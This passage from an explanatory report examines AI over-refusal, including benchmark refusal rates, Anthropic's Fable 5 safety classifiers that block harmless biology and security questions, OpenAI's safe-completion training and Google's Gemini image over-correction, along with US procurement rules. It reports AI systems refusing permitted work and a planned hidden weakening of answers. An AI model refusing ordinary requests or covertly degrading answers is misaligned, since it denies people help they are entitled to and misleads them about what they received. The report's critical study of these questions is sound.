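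Anthropic ran these Fable 5 tests with the fallback to a weaker model switched on, so a harmless request that the weaker model answered presumably counted as answered. The 0.01% therefore understates how often Fable 5 itself was unavailable. Anthropic also reports that its later model Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Refusal rates can look very different when all the prompts come from a single sensitive field. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on 36 prompts about biological research, running each prompt five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 81% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 97%, compared with 0.6% for both Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro. These totals include borderline requests that a cautious developer may want refused, but Opus 4.7 also refused 55 of 60 attempts in the benign tier. That tier has only 12 different prompts, so another dozen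 could produce a very different rate. Nova Pro's low rate also depended on how the prompts were framed, rising from 0.6% to 87% under one alternative framing.

The most realistic prompts are ones that people actually sent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. This sample cannot give an overall rate of over-refusal because it leaves out the everyday requests that make up most use. Counting blocked requests in live traffic can give an overall rate, but only if someone reviews them to find out how many were harmless.

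### OpenAI's safe completions

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe a change in what the company trains its models to judge. It had trained earlier models to assess the request, then either comply or refuse. As a result, its o3 model fully answered one question about igniting pyrotechnics but flatly refused another that asked for the same details in more suspicious wording. The approach also worked poorly for dual-use subjects such as biology, where a general explanation may be safe but exact instructions may be dangerous.

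For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to assess its answer instead. The model can answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest alternatives. One reward model scores the answer's helpfulness, h, and another its safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h·s

The scores below are invented for a question about a dangerous chemical.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
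| Exact instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

When training subtracts a penalty from the reward, high helpfulness can sometimes outweigh a serious violation. Multiplying helpfulness by the safety score s prevents this when s is zero. However, an answer with a mild violation can still get a higher reward than the fully safe explanation. For example, an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.8 gets 0.72, which is more than the safe explanation gets.

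Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether they received the new training, to isolate its effect. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
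|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

Clearly unsafe answers fell by a third in the small model, and GPT-5 gave half as many as o3. The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 43% of o3's.

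The benefit to people with legitimate requests is less certain. The helpfulness of the small model's safe answers, which an automated grader scored from 1 to 4, rose by more than a point on malicious requests but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. Part of the larger gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal gets 1 and safety advice gets 2, so a model can gain a point without doing anything the user asked. The small model also became slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illicit acts, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures are probably less severe.

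### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Anthropic relied on separate classifiers when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It said that requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, would go to Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would be notified. Selected partners could use Mythos 5, the same model with some of these safeguards lifted.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This fits the cost rule above, since Anthropic feared catastrophic misuse and could offer a capable fallback. At launch it diverted almost all biology queries, a restriction comparable in breadth to Google's later-stage remedy of having Gemini refuse to draw people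 at all.

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. This is not a false positive rate for requests, because it counts sessions and includes requests that Anthropic meant to divert. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt almost 10% of sessions that contain 20 such requests.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that outside evaluators triggered the safeguards more often. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects, and nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions.

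The effect of a diversion on the user depends on the weaker model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.2% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.6% when those questions counted as failures. The fallback therefore preserved most of the product's usefulness on that test. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks that involved Opus 4.8, although the diverted tasks may have been harder. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface have to enable the fallback themselves; otherwise, a flagged request gets no answer.

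Anthropic initially planned to reduce Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models without telling the user, according to the original wording quoted by Willison (2026). The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon apologised and made the limit visible, but warned of more false positives (Fortune, 2026). A hidden limit can do more damage than a refusal, because a wrongly affected user may rely on the weakened answer and has no reason to try another model.

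Anthropic then adjusted the classifiers several times:

- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned after a suspension caused by US export controls. A new cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.
- On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.
- On 1 September, it released Fable 5.1. Some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

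According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff did more than move a threshold in August. They rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt specific harmless uses, then retrained it on new examples. A classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can make fewer mistakes without letting more harm through. Anthropic says the new one still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no before-and-after catch rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change let some harmful requests through.

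Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. The card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so a harmless request inside the deliberate safety margin does not count as one, although the user experiences the same interruption.

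### Who bears the wrongful blocks

The average fallback rate across all sessions can look small even when a few users trigger the filter constantly. If 4% of sessions concern biology and all of them trigger a fallback, while only 1% of other sessions do, the overall rate is about 5%.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated outside test by an unnamed author, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

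| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question concerned natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions are too few to establish that school biology is blocked more often than virology, but the contrast with mathematics and philosophy is too large to be chance. The result for computer security seems to contradict Vals AI's experience, probably because these exam questions test concepts, whereas the classifier targets practical tasks.

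Security professionals have complained about the fallback. A tester quoted by SecurityBrief found that terms central to routine defensive work, including references to known software flaws, frequently triggered it. The tester gave no count and compared the experience with a "5% false-positive rate", which misreads Anthropic's figure for sessions. Anthropic's own advice still supports the general complaint. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and does not recommend these models for professional biology research or drug development.

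Anthropic also charges some users for certain requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The classifiers read files and search results as well as the user's message, so someone else's document can trigger a block. After a conversation switches to the weaker model, it stays there until the user changes it back.

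Anthropic found that Fable 5 refused political requests more often than other recent models did, mainly when users wanted a one-sided essay or the model's own opinion. Most of the responses counted as refusals were partial or balanced answers. When the model refused only one side, it did so roughly evenly across political directions.

There is less evidence on language. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests of filters on answers to refugees and asylum seekers, in which the same policies produced different scores when written in English and in Farsi. This shows that a filter can be inconsistent between languages, but not that Farsi speakers face more wrongful blocks. Anthropic's pooled results could hide such a difference, because an over-refusal rate of 0.35% across seven equally tested languages could mean 0.05% in six of them and 2.15% in the seventh.

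The best-known evidence on dialect bias comes from older toxicity filters. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when their writers identified as African American. A chatbot filter trained on similarly biased judgements could make the same error. The result may not apply to a classifier for biological weapons or cyberattacks, which detects different content.

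Anthropic has begun to offer vetted life scientists looser safeguards, in effect a separate threshold based on profession. There is a statistical case for this. If only one in 100,000 requests from verified scientists were harmful, and the filter caught 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless ones, 99.8% of the requests it blocked would be harmless. But verification doesn't help students, independent researchers and others who ask the same harmless questions but lack credentials that a company will accept.

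## Google's Gemini images and a bias correction that went too far

In February 2024, a mistake in a bias correction led Google's Gemini chatbot to generate false pictures. A mistake in a chatbot's filter, by comparison, leaves the user without an answer. The US government later cited the Gemini case in an order on which AI models it may buy.

Google was trying to correct a real bias. An image generator learns from captioned pictures, then draws whatever best fits a written request, called a prompt. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 43 occupations in which generators came within 5% of US workforce figures for only eight. In another study it cites, women were about 10% of the people generated for the prompt "engineer", although they made up 25% of the training set. Generators exaggerate such imbalances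 because they tend to draw the most likely kind of person.

Filters meant to prevent other harms can add to bias. OpenAI found that removing unwanted pictures from the training data for its DALL-E 2 generator created or amplified demographic biases. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI later loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images. This reduced the bias against drawing women, because the filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of them.

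### OpenAI's change to DALL-E 2

In 2022 OpenAI added a correction to DALL-E 2 to make its images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. The correction applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the correction.

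OpenAI gave only the ratio, which could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure also measures only variety, not how often the corrected pictures matched the request.

The company said the technique worked "at the system level" but did not describe it further. One common method adds words to the prompt, so that "doctor" becomes "female doctor". It works on models that a developer cannot retrain. Smith and colleagues call it a superficial patch because the model's associations stay the same.

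### The suspension of February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google added a feature to Gemini that generated pictures of people using a model called Imagen 2. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon shared images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people. Google suspended the feature on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

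The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) attributed the problems to two errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts. He said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group or to produce inaccurate historical images. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the tool's biased responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before launches, according to NPR (2024).

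Google confirmed that it had tuned Gemini to produce varied images, but did not say how. Tuning could mean retraining the image model, giving the chatbot standing instructions or rewriting users' prompts. Adding demographic terms to every prompt would produce pictures like the ones users saw, but Raghavan does not mention this in his account.

Outsiders also disagreed about the motive. Some blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture and others saw an honest mistake, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. Raghavan's account fits either view, because it shows that Google wanted variety but doesn't show that anyone knew of the false images before launch and accepted them.

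### When the target applies

A correction of this kind has a target, which is the mix of people that the developer wants. It also needs a condition that determines when to use the target. For a prompt x,

output mix = c(x)·target + (1 − c(x))·default(x)

where default(x) is the mix the model would draw without a correction, and c(x) is 1 when the target applies and 0 when it does not.

Suppose the target is an equal mix of four racial groups, one of them white. The table gives the share of pictures showing a white person under three possible conditions. The figures are invented, and the first two prompts are based on Raghavan's examples.

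| Prompt | No correction | Always correct | Correct unless the prompt names a group | Correct only where a mix fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | 90% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | 100% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| A German soldier in 1943 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

If the correction always applies, three-quarters of the pictures of the veterinarian do not match the request. Checking the prompt for group words, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2, solves that problem. This check does not help with the soldier, because that prompt contains no word for race. To exempt that prompt, the system needs information about who served in the German army.

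Ordinary testing can easily miss this failure. If 2% of prompts about people have a historical setting like the soldier's, checking only for group words makes 1.5% of all pictures false. An average accuracy score would hardly change, but anyone who saw one of those pictures would notice the mistake.

Turning the correction off for every historical prompt would not guarantee accurate pictures either. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used three open models to generate 30,000 images of everyday activities in different periods. The mix of sexes and races in the images often differed from a language model's estimates of what was plausible for the period, though those estimates are a rough standard.

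### Testing for stereotypes and over-correction together

A test that rewards variety alone would have given Gemini a good score. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, therefore used 60 prompts of different kinds. Twenty, such as "farmer", leave sex and race open, 20 imply a particular sex and 20 imply a particular race. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt and calculated two scores:

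- Precision is the share of the groups drawn that fit the prompt. A model that draws both men and women for "pope" has a precision of 50% for sex.
- Recall is the share of the fitting groups that the model draws. A model that draws only men for "farmer" has a recall of 50% for sex.

Nearly all the models had high precision, but many had low recall, including Google's Imagen 3 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, so stereotyping was more common than over-correction in mid-2025. Adobe's Firefly was the exception. It had the highest recall but generated more people who did not fit the prompt.

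Friedrich and colleagues then tried several corrections on the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding traits at random increased variety but put people where they did not belong. In the best method, the language model Llama 3 judged which traits the prompt left open and rewrote the prompt accordingly. This method had the highest precision and recall, even compared with Firefly.

That result depends on the researchers' judgement of what each prompt implies. They treat "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office, so a picture of a fictional female president counts as an error. Their list of prompts that imply a race includes "Olympic medal winner", which is hard to defend.

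*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proves that accuracy and variety conflict when a question has one correct answer. It measures variety by entropy, which is 1 for an even mix and 0 when every answer names the same group. With two possible answers, the maximum entropy is 1 for a model that is right half the time, 0.47 for one that is right 90% of the time, and 0 for one that is always right. But a model can be accurate on factual questions and varied on open ones if it can tell them apart.

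Language models did this far better than image models. GPT-4o answered 96% of factual questions about sex correctly and scored 98 out of 100 for fairness between the sexes on questions where facts about groups should not decide the answer. Huang and colleagues also asked image models for portraits of groups, such as the one with the highest income. The best image model, DALL-E 3, chose the right sex 58% of the time (50% by guessing) and the right race 30% of the time (25% by guessing). This gap helps explain why it is so useful to have a language model read the prompt first.

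### Google's pictures of people since the suspension

By September 2025, researchers were again using a Google model, Imagen 4, to generate images of people. *Prompting Away Stereotypes* (2025) compares ordinary prompts with prompts designed to counter stereotypes.

| Occupation | White, ordinary prompt | White, counter-stereotype prompt | Women, ordinary prompt | Women, counter-stereotype prompt |
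|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Software engineer | 100% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Teacher | 80% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Athlete | 50% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Nurse | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The images of software engineers changed from one stereotype to nearly the opposite. Each figure comes from only about ten images, but chance is unlikely to explain the absence of white executives. If the model had drawn Asian, Black and white people equally often, a set of nine pictures would include no white people less than 3% of the time. In this test the prompt included a request for the change, whereas Gemini's users in 2024 had not asked for one.

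Without such a request, Google's models now seem to err the other way. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) used prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" to generate 1,600 images each with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Software labelled 96% of the people in Gemini's images white, none Black or Asian, and 94% women. It labelled 97% of the people in the OpenAI model's images white and 71% men. Changing "a human being" to "someone" in the prompt cut the OpenAI model's share of men from 99% to 28%.

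The racial figures are uncertain because they come from DeepFace, a program that misclassified race in 38% of cases when Huang and colleagues checked it by hand. Skin colour, measured separately, varied more in Gemini's pictures than in the OpenAI model's, nearly 90% of which fell into the two lightest of six categories. Balestri used Google's developer interface, so the Gemini app may behave differently. Raghavan stressed in 2024 that the app's image feature was separate from Google's underlying models.

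### Newer corrections

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) presents a method that constrains bias correction to keep it from changing the user's request, tested on Gemini and GPT image models among others. A language model rewords the prompt, and the system accepts a new wording only if it makes the mix of people in the images fairer and stays similar enough to the original. The similarity score compares the two texts, so the system might still accept "a Black German soldier in 1943" as a small change.

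Training a generator to show a mix of people could also make it add people to pictures that should have none. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a check for this with 80 prompts for landscapes, food and other subjects without people. A person appeared in 1.6% of the trained model's pictures and 2.2% of the original's, so the training had not caused this side effect.

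An image generator that draws equal numbers of Black and white people can meet a target mix and still produce white faces that score higher for attractiveness. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, scored the attractiveness of 51,300 faces that 27 generators produced from prompts that never mentioned looks. On their two main automated measures, white faces scored 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations above Black faces. The same measures gave gaps of 0.23 and 0.38 in photographs of real people, so bias in the measures cannot explain the whole difference.

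### The case for and against correction

Critics object most strongly to corrections that users did not request and cannot see. A hidden correction replaces the user's request with the developer's view of how society should look, and in a historical picture it falsifies the record. The choice of target is also disputable. If women hold 20% of the jobs in a profession, a developer could aim for 20%, to match the workforce, or for 50%, to treat the sexes equally. Smith and colleagues found that researchers often choose equal shares without justifying the choice.

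Defenders of bias correction reply that an uncorrected generator is not neutral. Its default images can be further from reality than its training data, as with the engineers, and Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about who belongs to a group. A request for "a doctor" has no single correct answer, so a varied set of doctors is not false. On this view, Google's mistake was to apply a reasonable target without properly limiting when it applied.

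The tests by Friedrich and colleagues support the defenders' view that correction is feasible, since the best correction improved variety without losing accuracy, but they do not show which mix is right. Letting users decide is one way to avoid that dispute. *T-DIG* (2026) describes a system in which users state what should vary between pictures, including ethnicity or gender, though it acknowledges that people could also use it to produce stereotypes.

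### US rules on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order on which AI federal agencies may buy. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. The order sets two principles for language models. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

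The order's leading example is false pictures, but it defines the models it covers as ones that generate text. The December 2025 purchasing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to apply the documentation rules to image generators only "where practicable". For language models, sellers must supply basic documents and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts.

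In a paired test, a developer might ask a model for one essay supporting a higher minimum wage and one opposing it, then compare the answers. If the model refuses 20 of 100 requests from one side and 5 of 100 from the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. A model that refuses all 200 has no gap, which is levelling down again, so a developer needs the overall refusal rate as well as the gap. Claude Fable 5, for example, refuses political requests comparatively often but roughly evenly across sides.

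Paired tests also fit poorly with the truth-seeking principle when one side of a pair is factually wrong. Sahota, a technologist interviewed by Allyn (2025), asked whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counts as political. The American Bazaar reported that Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, called ideological neutrality in AI "unworkable" and predicted that companies would change their models' outputs to suit whoever was in power. Hickok (2026) criticised the December guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

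Agencies have since applied the principles differently. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that repeated the order's language about "ideological dogmas" (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). Technology companies objected to a revised draft (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The version that took effect on 19 October drops the ban on partisan judgements and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. It lets the government run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). A day later the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the original principles was mandatory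 and supplied sample contract language (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).
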